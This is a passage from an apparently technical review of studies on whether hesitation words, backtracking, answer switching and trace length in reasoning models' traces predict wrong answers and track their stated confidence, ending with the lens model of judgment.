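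They found no comparable signs of a right answer. Only "so" went with above-average accuracy in all four combinations, and they attribute that to chance. They conclude that words of doubt are more informative than words of certainty, but this result is partly due to their method. If a word appears in a fraction f of the traces, the accuracy of those traces can be at most 1/f times the average, because they can't contain more right answers than the full set does. A word that appears in 95% of traces therefore can't score above about 1.05. "So" and "therefore" are probably about that common.

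They also measured a hedging rate, the share of sentences that contain at least one hedge from a fixed list. Its correlation with correctness was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on Humanity's Last Exam. The −0.04 is indistinguishable from zero, and even −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The correlations may be weak partly because the list counts "would", "should" and "basically" along with "perhaps". Both models hedged more on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder benchmark, in a median of about 20% of sentences compared with 10% on Omni-MATH.

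Trace length predicted accuracy only on the easier benchmark, Omni-MATH, where accuracy fell by about 6.2% for every extra 1,000 words in R1's traces and by 3% in Claude's. Length didn't predict accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, which fits the earlier finding that it is a poor predictor where models rarely succeed. Some of the doubt words were still associated with errors there, which length can't explain. These estimates are rough because there were so few right answers. For R1, the ratio for "guess" was 0.69 ± 0.29.

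Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict errors from the 25 words, the length, the hedging rate and a measure of swings in tone. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Predictor | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the same benchmark | 0.354 | 0.229 |
| Network trained on the other benchmark | 0.239 | 0.263 |
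| "Wrong" if any of the five worst words appears | 0.305 | 0.215 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 0.065 | 0.085 |

The five-word rule does nearly as well as the network and far better than stated confidence. However, the test across benchmarks isn't fully independent, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose words that were associated with low accuracy on the same two benchmarks.

### "Wait" at the start of a paragraph

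In Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, the measure doesn't grow with length. Reasoning models tend to start a new paragraph when they move to a new step. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible first word of the paragraph, and averaged it over the n paragraph breaks in the trace:

p(word) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(word)

A longer trace has more breaks but not necessarily a higher average. The researchers used two competition maths benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond. These are some of the averages for R1-32B, which also appears in the studies of length.

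| First word | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| But | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| First | 2.5% | 0.8% |

"Therefore" was more than twice as probable in traces with right answers, so a word of certainty can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones if the measure is more sensitive than checking whether the word appears. However, the comparison doesn't hold the question fixed, and hard questions produce more wrong answers.

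Hwang and colleagues also distinguished two of the uses of "wait" in the train example. They cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer there, and tracked the probability it gave to the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability usually jumped at one point. A "wait" before the jump tended to extend or revise the reasoning, while one after it tended to come with phrases like "let me double-check", when the model had in effect settled on its answer. Someone who has only the text can't locate the jump, because that requires the correct answer and the model's probabilities.

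Some evidence also supports the habit explanation. The models s1.1-32B and R1-32B share a base model, but s1.1-32B learned to reason from about 1,000 traces and R1-32B from about 800,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-32B, but R1-32B's "waits" were about four times as likely to be followed by a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. Hwang and colleagues suspect that s1.1-32B learned to write "wait" from its small training set without learning when to write it.

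A word associated with wrong answers may still improve accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the words associated with errors, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Only s1.1-32B improved, by one percentage point. "Wait" may be a response to errors rather than a cause of them.

They report very high correlations between these word probabilities and the model's stated confidence, including two rank correlations of exactly 1. They probably compared averages for five or six levels of confidence, because QwQ-32B's rank correlation of 0.8286 is one of the few values possible with six data points. The result suggests that traces with higher stated confidence contain less hesitation on average, but it can't show how closely the two match in individual traces.

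### The hedge-to-verify ratio

Doubt might matter less if the model goes on to check its work. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, built this idea into a score,

HVR = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedges in the trace and v the number of words that indicate checking. The 1 prevents division by zero. A higher ratio is supposed to mean a less reliable answer.

In the counting example from the beginning, where the model wrongly answers 23, the ratio is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 if "maybe" is the only hedge on the list and "check" is the only checking word. If the list of hedges also includes "wait" and "hmm", the ratio is 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5. It would be 3 without the check, so checking halves the ratio even though the model missed its error.

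Because so much depends on the word lists, Pandey and colleagues build separate ones for each model. They ask several language models for words that express uncertainty and words that indicate checking, and keep those that most of the models agree on. They then collect 90 traces from the model they are studying and extract the words and short phrases that occur in at least nine of them. They use an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, to determine whether each phrase is closer to the hedges or to the checking words. They discard phrases that are close to neither group or about equally close to both. The method doesn't need graded answers, but the researchers set the thresholds for each model by inspection.

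The study tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond and samples from two other multiple-choice benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those had the right answer. The share of traces without hedges varied from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 96% is less impressive given that the models' overall accuracy was about 80%. This implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. An answer without hedges is quite safe to accept, but a single "maybe" is a poor reason to reject an answer.

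Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 hedge-free answers that the benchmarks marked wrong. They attribute 30 to bad answer keys or formatting, call 16 ambiguous and count only 8 as real mistakes, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. However, one person did this audit and checked only answers marked wrong. Bad answer keys could also have caused some wrong answers to be marked right, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

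As a score for ranking all the answers, the ratio did about as well as stated confidence. These are average AUROCs.

| Score | All seven models | Four with full traces | Three with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Length and confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio and confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |

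Adding the ratio to stated confidence significantly improved on stated confidence alone. If the models' stated confidence had been derived from the balance of hedges and checks, combining the two measures should have done no better than using one. The ratio combined with confidence significantly outperformed length combined with confidence only for the models with full traces.

### Hesitation in repeated attempts at one question

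Hassid and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones failed more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for expressions of doubt and mostly found no difference.

Their main dataset has 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three text benchmarks and three with images. They used GPT-4o, rather than word counts, to label whether each trace expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion. This avoids counting the "wait" in "the average wait" as hesitation. However, GPT-4o was also given the correct answer, which could have influenced its labels.

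Reasoning training makes such expressions three to seven times as common. On MATH-500, they appeared in 43.5% of the traces from reasoning models and 8.1% of those from the others. To find out whether a behaviour goes with right answers, Nyandwi and colleagues calculate what they call its lift:

Lift = P(right | behaviour present) − P(right | behaviour absent)

On the text benchmarks, answers were right 51.4% of the time when the trace expressed doubt and 65.3% when it didn't, a drop of 13.9 percentage points. On the image benchmarks, the drop was 16.1 points.

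Among the text-only reasoning models, 49.7% of traces with wrong answers expressed doubt, compared with 34.9% of traces with right answers. Used as a yes-or-no cue, doubt has an AUROC of 0.57 in these models. In the ordinary models, the shares were 11.9% and 4.7%. Doubt was therefore about 2.5 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones in ordinary models, but only 1.4 times as common in reasoning models, so "I'm not sure" is weaker evidence of a wrong answer when a reasoning model writes it.

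Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, using eight attempts at each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B. For the reasoning version, attempts that expressed doubt were 0.6 points more accurate than those that did not (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +3.4). For the ordinary version, they were 9.4 points less accurate. On a benchmark of maths problems with images, neither version of a related model showed a clear difference.

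For reasoning models, much of the link between doubt and errors may come from differences between questions. If so, length could identify a failed attempt where the presence of doubt could not. However, this evidence comes from small models and fairly easy maths, and the label treats one "maybe" the same as fifty. Pandey and colleagues found hedges in about 96% of the traces from a Qwen3 model of the same size, yet their ratio had an AUROC of about 0.8 on two of the three benchmarks. The amount of hedging may therefore matter even if its presence doesn't, but the 0.8 may instead come from differences between questions, which their design doesn't rule out.

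In the same study, "confidence calibration" was one of the best signs of a right answer, with 99.6% accuracy when it was present and 20.0% when it was absent. The label records GPT-4o's opinion on whether the tone of the trace suits the strength of the reasoning, not the model's stated confidence. Information that an answer is wrong could easily bias GPT-4o toward calling the tone overconfident. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was rare for lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning wasn't, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

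They list "wait" as a typical sign of self-correction rather than doubt, and self-correction was associated with right answers. Hwang and colleagues found that "Wait" was associated with wrong answers. Both results can be true because the word often appears without a successful correction.

### Using one model's words on another

The words that best predict whether an answer is right differ between models. On Omni-MATH, R1 was right 42% as often as usual when its trace contained "guess", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 80% as often. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the same list of predictive words in R1-distilled models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B shares a base model with R1-32B but was trained differently, and "Wait" wasn't among its five strongest signs of error. The word "The" at the start of a paragraph went with right answers in R1-32B and with wrong ones in QwQ-32B.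 Which words are predictive seems to depend more on a model's training than on its size.

The frequency of doubt can change with model size, though. In one series of reasoning models, Nyandwi and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 66.7% of traces from the 2-billion-parameter model and 43.7% of those from the 32-billion-parameter model. A cut-off for doubt that suited the small model would accept too many of the large model's answers.

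The word lists seem to transfer more easily to a new dataset than to a new model. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt their lists from traces on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and used them on the original three datasets. Excluding Gemini's results, the AUROC of the ratio combined with stated confidence fell by only 0.003 on average. But when they used their general list instead of the one built for Claude, the ratio's AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.834 to 0.700.

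Prompts can also change how often a model expresses doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and the share of MATH-500 traces with doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%, but most answers were still right, so the presence of doubt under such a prompt is almost useless to a user. Prompts that suppress hedging could be worse for Pandey and colleagues, whose method accepts any trace without hedges. They list this as an untested weakness. The abstract in the ICML conference listing for *SELFDOUBT* calls the method a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic", which is more modest than the earlier "production-ready foundation".

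### Summaries in place of traces

All of these methods need reasoning text to analyze, and developers of commercial models don't always provide the full trace. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they could get its complete traces. A year later, Pandey and colleagues had only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method of Hwang and colleagues can't be used on such models, since it also requires the probabilities of individual tokens.

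If a summary of a reasoning trace contains no "maybe", the model may not have hedged, or the hedge may have been left out of the summary. Summaries contained no hedges 35.4% of the time, twice as often as full traces. When a summary had no hedges, the answer was still right 98.1% of the time for Claude and 94.8% for Grok. The ratio's average AUROC was somewhat lower on summaries (0.729) than on full traces (0.767), but this may be because the models were different.

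Gemini was the exception, as only 7 of its 775 summaries had no hedges, and 4 of those 7 had the right answer. Pandey and colleagues say that its summaries contain too little text to work with, which is hard to reconcile with finding a hedge in 99% of them. Gemini also had the loosest threshold for counting a phrase as a hedge, so its list may have included phrases that have little to do with doubt.

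These results don't guarantee that the counts will work on newer models. A developer can change how it summarizes traces without changing the model, and a list of hedges built from the old summaries might then fail. The counts could also fail on full traces if models stopped writing them in ordinary prose. A trace in private shorthand would contain no "maybe" or "perhaps", so a rule that accepts traces without hedges would accept it.

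Nyandwi and colleagues looked for doubt in the visible final responses of seven frontier models from five developers on GPQA-Diamond. About a third of the responses expressed doubt, and 51.5% of those were right, compared with 74.6% of the rest. This gap is larger than the one in the small models' traces, but both could arise because models express doubt more often on harder questions.

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, a paper for a 2026 conference on educational data mining, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label teachers' remarks in maths lessons and write a short explanation for each label. The labels covered moves such as restating a student's answer or pressing the student for reasons. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the words of an explanation whether the label matched the experts'. The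 classifier was correct for 81% of 6,110 explanations from transcripts it had not seen. Judging from the paper's published scores, always picking the more common outcome would have been correct about 54% of the time.

Explanations of wrong labels contained more hedges and fewer causal words such as "because" than explanations of right labels. The difference in causal words is tiny, at 0.18 per 100 words for right labels and 0.12 for wrong ones, so fewer than one in 25 explanations of 20 words would contain any. The paper's example of a hedge is also unconvincing. In it, the explanation of a wrong label describes a student's question about a measurement that "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Here "might" is part of the maths under discussion and expresses no doubt about the label. The sentence also contains "because", which was more common in explanations of right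 labels.

Much of the classifier's success seems to come from words that describe the teacher's remark. Restating means repeating the student's words exactly, so when a model labelled a remark as restating, "verbatim" in its explanation suggested that the label was right and "rephrase" that it was wrong. Comparing the explanation with a definition in this way is good for catching errors, but it doesn't depend on signs of hesitation. The classifier was least successful with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose explanations of wrong labels may have read more like its explanations of right ones.

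## Observational studies of backtracking, answer switching and self-checking

Hesitation markers are only an indirect sign of what happened in a trace. Several research groups have instead tried to count how often the model abandons an approach, proposes an answer, changes it or checks it. These events are harder to identify than words, and each method of identifying them produces different kinds of errors.

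### Identifying events in a trace

The simplest method is a keyword search. Hassid and colleagues counted a backtrack wherever a trace contained one of ten words and phrases, including "but", "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "going back". This search counts many uses of "but" that have nothing to do with backtracking, and it can miss real backtracks. In the counting example from the beginning, it would find the backtracks at "Wait" and "Hmm", but not the one where the model stops writing out the list ("no, too long, back to the two counts").

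A script can search the trace for the model's final answer. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) splits the trace at "Wait" and "But", or at paragraph breaks, and takes the earliest piece that contains that answer. In the example, this method would find 23 but not 26, because the model didn't end up with 26. It can locate where the model reached its final answer, but it can't detect answer switching. It also has trouble with multiple choice, where a model may argue for an option without naming its letter.

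Researchers can instead use a language model to label the trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b mark every line that reached a candidate answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it found in 100 traces, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, used an annotator model to find answer proposals in reasoning traces, and checked both how often it picked the wrong sentences and how often it missed real proposals. They define an answer proposal as a sentence that gives an answer and after which the reasoning model could plausibly stop. On maths problems, 91% of the sentences the annotator picked were real proposals according to the researchers' own labels, and it found 79% of the real ones. On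 multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. These figures may be optimistic, since the researchers had refined the annotator's instructions on the same 60 traces.

If the annotator misses a proposal that the model later rejected, a trace with two answers will appear to have one. The definition also excludes hedged guesses such as "maybe the answer is C", so a trace could discuss a rival answer at length without that answer counting as a proposal.

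### Backtracks and trace length

On the competition maths problems, the keyword search by Hassid and colleagues found far more backtracks in traces with wrong answers.

| Model | Backtracks, right answers | Backtracks, wrong answers | Tokens per backtrack, right answers | Tokens per backtrack, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| R1-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
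| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| R1-670B | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

The paper calls the last two columns the average length of a backtrack, and suggests that successful traces explore fewer paths in more depth. But the number is in effect the trace's length divided by its keyword count. A high value means that the keywords are sparse, and doesn't show how long the model pursued any particular path.

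To control for trace length, Hassid and colleagues sorted the traces into bins 5,000 tokens wide. Among R1-32B's maths traces of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, those with right answers averaged 88 backtracks and those with wrong answers 166. The difference was in the same direction in nearly every bin for three of the four models. (Within a bin, "fewer backtracks" and "longer backtracks" are the same finding, because the length is roughly fixed.)

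R1-670B, the most accurate of the four, was the exception. In six of its seven maths bins, traces with right answers contained slightly more backtracks, so its totals of 188 and 323 seem to reflect length alone. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the model backtracked less when it was right, but only in traces of up to 15,000 tokens.

The bins also mix different problems. A wrong trace of 7,000 tokens probably comes from a harder problem than a correct trace of the same length, and the model may backtrack more on hard problems whether or not it succeeds.

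### Abandoned approaches and repeated calculations

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided what they call overthinking into six behaviours that a script can detect.

| Behaviour | What the script measures |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Overlap in five-word sequences between separate passages |
| Hedging | Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure", per 100 tokens |
| Abandonment | Phrases such as "dead end", "let me try another" and "alternatively" |
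| Contradiction | Phrases such as "can't be right" and "which is impossible" |
| Recomputation | Numbers that turn up three or more times in calculations |
| Length outlier | A trace much longer than the model's other attempts at the problem |

The strongest single predictor of failure was abandoning an approach, which was 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces. An appendix gives the same figures for the word "alternatively" alone, so that word may account for most of the result. Hwang and colleagues had also found "Alternatively" more likely to open a paragraph in traces with wrong answers.

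The abandonment score is a raw count, and Lee and colleagues don't report the ratio after adjusting for length. Adjusting could matter a lot, because on hard problems their main model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, tended either to finish within 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or to use 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy.

They did compare some behaviours at similar lengths, using 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They divided the 960 traces into fifths by word count and calculated the rate of each behaviour per 100 words. In the shortest fifth, the recomputation rate was 14.6 in wrong traces and 4.9 in right ones. In the next fifth the rates were 9.9 and 5.2, and wrong traces had the higher rate in every fifth but the longest. Self-contradiction phrases were also more frequent in wrong traces of similar length, but the difference was smaller and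 the phrases appeared less than once per 2,000 words. The hedging rate was about 0.5 per 100 words whether the answer was right or wrong.

The recomputation measure may count numbers that repeat even though the model recalculates nothing. Small numbers such as 2 can easily appear three times in ordinary algebra. A model that has no method and tries one value after another will also repeat many numbers. Lee and colleagues print a failed trace in which the model does this, substituting values into a geometry problem until it runs out of space. The measure may therefore detect brute-force search as well as repeated checking. It also has the same problem as the length bins above, because short successful traces may come from problems that need little arithmetic.

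A contradiction can be a good sign if the model resolves it. Lee and colleagues developed a training method that penalizes reasoning that leads away from a right answer. Adding it to Dr. GRPO training reduced how often the model abandoned an approach, from 1.80 to 1.07 times per trace, but increased how often it contradicted itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 times. Average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.4%. They conclude that the model had learned to notice and fix its errors. That may be right on average, but on AIME 2025 contradictions rose while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

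### Checking an answer and changing it

Cheng and colleagues counted answer proposals in about 9,400 traces on questions from three maths benchmarks and two multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept only traces in which the model reached an answer. They later steered backtracking by altering the models' activations.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals in traces with two answers | Proposals in all traces |
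|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| R1-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 | 5.7 |

About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet across all traces the models proposed an answer about 8 times per trace on average. Traces with one distinct answer averaged 5 to 9 proposals, depending on the model. So the models usually reached an answer, checked it several times and kept it.

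A keyword search would count many of these checks as backtracks. When the trace continued after a proposed answer, the model's next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar 52% to 62% of the time. An Olmo trace in which the model proposes the same answer eight or nine times therefore typically contains four or five of these words directly after a proposal, even though the model never changed its answer.

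Studies need to count repeated checking and answer switching separately. Suppose a model proposes 23 four times in one trace, and 26, 23, 26 and 23 in another. Both traces contain four proposals and perhaps three "waits", but every check in the first confirmed the answer, while the model switched answers three times in the second. If the model bases its stated confidence on what the trace shows, the first should make it more confident and the second less. A regression of stated confidence on total backtracks would mix these opposite effects and could find no relationship. Counting only proposals doesn't solve the problem, because traces with two different answers contain about twice as many proposals as traces with one.

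Repeated checking may not indicate difficulty. Kang and colleagues analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks and found more candidate answers per trace on the easier benchmarks. On the harder ones, the first candidate came later. Models may therefore produce long traces on hard problems because they take a while to reach any answer, and on easy problems because they keep checking.

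The counts by Cheng and colleagues only partly agree. In traces with one answer, R1-32B made more proposals on GSM8K (6.2), a set of grade-school problems, than on the much harder AIME 2026 (4.7). Olmo and Qwen made slightly more on AIME. All three models made fewer proposals on GPQA-Diamond than on any of the maths benchmarks, so the kind of question may matter more than its difficulty.

The amount of checking also depends on training. Kang and colleagues took successful traces in which the right answer came up more than six times and made six versions of them, cut off after the first through the sixth candidate answer. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on traces with six candidates wrote longer traces and were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. More accurate first answers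 accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement, and later corrections for 0.3 points. So a model that checks more can be more accurate than another even when its checks add little accuracy.

Checking can also cause a wrong answer even if the model never switches answers. Lee and colleagues describe two AIME 2025 problems on which Nemotron reached the right answer several times but kept verifying it and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. A model that stops checking isn't necessarily confident. Cheng and colleagues noticed traces in which the model settled for an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

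### Whether switching repairs an answer or spoils it

Most self-checks leave the answer unchanged. Kang and colleagues treat the text between two successive candidate answers as a reflection and compare the answers before and after it. In over 90% of reflections, a right answer stayed right or the model repeated the same wrong one. A wrong answer became right in fewer than 2% of reflections for most models. These percentages are per reflection, so a trace with 20 reflections counts 20 times as much as a trace with one.

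Across whole traces, the text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This gain counts wrong answers corrected minus correct answers made wrong. If the first answer is wrong, the final one usually is too, and the trace may include several checks that found no problem.

Lee and colleagues use the term "answer drift" for traces that contain the right answer but end with a wrong one. They cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that in such cases, explicit reconsideration came before the model abandoned an approach more than 67% of the time. Using this as a warning sign would also require knowing how often the same sequence occurs in traces that end correctly.

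The best evidence on what happens after a proposal comes from Cheng and colleagues, who restarted the models four times from each selected proposal and let them continue normally. They used questions that the model had answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. From a wrong proposal, the models ended with the right answer 16% to 17% of the time and with the same wrong answer 72% to 80% of the time. From a right proposal, they ended with a wrong answer 7% to 12% of the time.

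If half of the proposals on such questions are right, these rates imply that when the answer changes after a proposal, the final answer is right 58% of the time for Olmo and 46% for Qwen and R1-32B, compared with 53% to 56% when the answer doesn't change. A change of answer therefore indicates very little about whether the final answer is right on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Switching might still predict errors across a benchmark, because switches should be more common on questions that the model finds difficult.

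This calculation is rough because it uses only 40 to 68 proposals of each kind per model. Many of the proposals were also the last in their original traces, where models rarely change their answer, so the rates probably understate how often models change an answer mid-trace.

### Wrong answers without visible doubt

A model can go wrong early and never reconsider. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers made reasoning models answer from their first reasoning step alone. When that answer was wrong, the answer after the full trace was likely to be wrong too. The models wrote about as much after a wrong first step as after a right one, so the length of the remaining trace gave little indication of whether the first step was right.

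Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, distinguish committed failure, where the model settles on a wrong path early in the trace, from persistent uncertainty, where it stays unsure throughout. To tell them apart, they trained classifiers to predict failure from measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, calculated from the model's token probabilities. Some classifiers used only the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace, and others used the whole trace. If a classifier did better with an early part than with the whole, they concluded that the model had committed early and that the later tokens only added noise.

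The researchers put 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset in the committed category and nine in the other, but the evidence for the distinction is fairly weak. The advantage of the early part averaged only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. They emphasize that all 14 committed combinations showed this advantage, but a combination had to show it to be put in that category. They also chose the best of up to six early cut-offs, which would tend to produce a small advantage by chance.

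On their account, a committed model should make the same mistake on every attempt at a question, so agreement between attempts should be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. But they class Gemma4-31B on GPQA-Diamond as weakly committed, and agreement predicted failures there about as well as it did for two model-benchmark pairs they class as persistently uncertain.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports that, on tasks with several valid solutions, models' commitment to their final solution built up over much of the trace. For one model, OLMo, median commitment first reached 90% halfway through the reasoning in one version of the task and 70% of the way through in another. Commitment jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, around when the model first tried out a solution. These results concern the choice among valid solutions, so errors may develop differently.

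Thoria and colleagues classify combinations of model and dataset rather than individual answers, and they don't count words. Their results therefore can't show how many wrong answers come without visible hesitation. That number matters because it limits how well any cue can work. Let s be the share of wrong answers whose traces look, as far as the cue is concerned, just like traces with right answers. The cue is no better than chance on those, so even if it works perfectly on all the others,

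AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

The highest AUROC that answer switching could reach is low. Qwen 3 32B got about 33% of GPQA-Diamond answers wrong, but only 9% of its traces contained more than one distinct answer. Even if all those traces had ended in wrong answers, they would account for only about 27% of the errors. The share of errors without a switch, s, would then be about 0.73, which limits the AUROC to 0.63. The same calculation gives limits of 0.65 for R1-32B and 0.78 for Olmo, which switched more often. The true AUROCs must be lower, because some switches lead to right answers. Counting rival answers that the model considered but never proposed might raise the limit.

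For hesitation, s depends heavily on the definition. In Pandey and colleagues' data, only about 5% of the wrong answers came from traces without a hedge, so missing hedges barely limit the cue. The bigger problem in that data is that most traces with right answers also contain hedges. But in the Nyandwi study, GPT-4o labeled about half of the wrong traces from text-only reasoning models as expressing no doubt. With s at 0.5, a cue based on those labels can't exceed 0.75.

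Combining cues can raise the limit, because an error that involves no switch may still come with an unusually long trace. But some errors, such as a misremembered fact that the model states once and builds on, may show none of the cues. The same limit applies to the model's stated confidence if the model bases it on these cues alone.

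## How much of stated confidence the cues account for statistically

A cue can predict wrong answers without affecting the model's stated confidence. The instruction-tuned models that give near-maximum confidence to almost every answer, whatever their responses contain, are an extreme case. Conversely, a model might lower its confidence whenever its trace runs long, even on questions where long traces don't predict wrong answers. Most observational studies measure only the link between cues and errors. To find out how much of the stated confidence the cues account for, researchers also need to measure the link between cues and confidence, and they need a way to combine the two.

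### The lens model

Psychologists have used the lens model since the middle of the last century to study how much of a judgment cues account for. It describes someone who judges a thing they can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can, such as today's temperature. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fritz Heider and his colleague Egon Brunswik, who developed it. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied it to ten clinical psychologists who estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47.

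For a reasoning model, the thing to be judged is whether the answer is right, the cues are trace length, hesitation markers and so on, and the judgment is the stated confidence. A researcher fits two regressions, one that predicts correctness from the cues and one that predicts stated confidence from the same cues. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an equation linking two such regressions in 1964, and Tucker proposed an alternative version the same year. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as

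r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between stated confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) | 0.45 |
| Rₑ | Correlation between correctness and the cue formula that best predicts it | 0.45 |
| Rₛ | Correlation between stated confidence and the cue formula that best predicts it | 0.50 |
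| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two formulas | 0.90 |
| C | Correlation between the errors of the two formulas | 0.32 |

The first term is the part of the link between confidence and correctness that the cues account for. It equals 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.20. The second term must be the remaining 0.25, so C is 0.25 / (0.89 × 0.87), or about 0.32.

The cues explain 25% (Rₛ²) of the variance in this model's stated confidence. They account for 0.20 of the 0.45 correlation between that confidence and correctness. The part of the model's confidence that the cues don't predict is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

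The equation holds however the model arrives at its confidence. The errors in a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation always splits into these two parts, even though correctness can only be 0 or 1. With a single cue, G is 1 or −1 and C is the partial correlation between confidence and correctness, controlling for that cue.

Karelaia and Hogarth list more ordinary causes of a positive C than direct access. The researcher may have left out a cue, or the judge may use the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. Their meta-analysis covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers on human judges. On average, r was 0.55, Rₑ 0.79, Rₛ 0.80, G 0.81 and C 0.05. C was higher on tasks where people had to work out the cue values themselves (0.13) than on tasks where the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that the judges were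 using information the researchers hadn't included.

A model reading its own trace is in much the same position, because it isn't given a list of cue values. A C of 0.32 could therefore come from information that is plainly in the text but that nobody measured.

### Trace length and stated confidence

Devic and colleagues give the most detailed figures, which are for trace length. They describe length and stated confidence as only loosely correlated, but they are inconsistent about what they measured. In the caption of the relevant plot, they say it shows rank correlations between the two signals, calculated separately for each dataset, with the prompt that asks for a phrase. In the text, they say the same plot shows a correlation between the AUROC of confidence and the AUROC of length, which they call fairly strong for every model except R1-Distill.

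The caption is probably right. The plot shows a spread over the ten datasets for each model, whereas correlating AUROCs across datasets would give one number per model. The text's claim may also be true, because both signals do well on TriviaQA and badly on SuperGPQA, but that wouldn't show that they agree about individual answers.

The plot has a scale running from 0.1 to 0.7 but no exact values. A rough estimate is possible from the AUROCs, since adding two signals helps less the more they overlap. Suppose both signals are normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Then

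z(sum) = (z(confidence) + z(length)) / √(2 + 2ρ)

where z converts an AUROC to the matching point on the standard normal curve, and ρ is the correlation between the two signals among answers that are all right or all wrong. For iw-SFT with the 0-to-100 prompt, the average AUROCs of 0.745, 0.738 and 0.766 give z values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.73, so ρ is about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1 and 0.3 for R1-Distill. Squaring these suggests that length accounts for between a tenth and a third of the variance in stated confidence. With the phrase prompt the correlations come out lower, between about 0.1 and 0.4.

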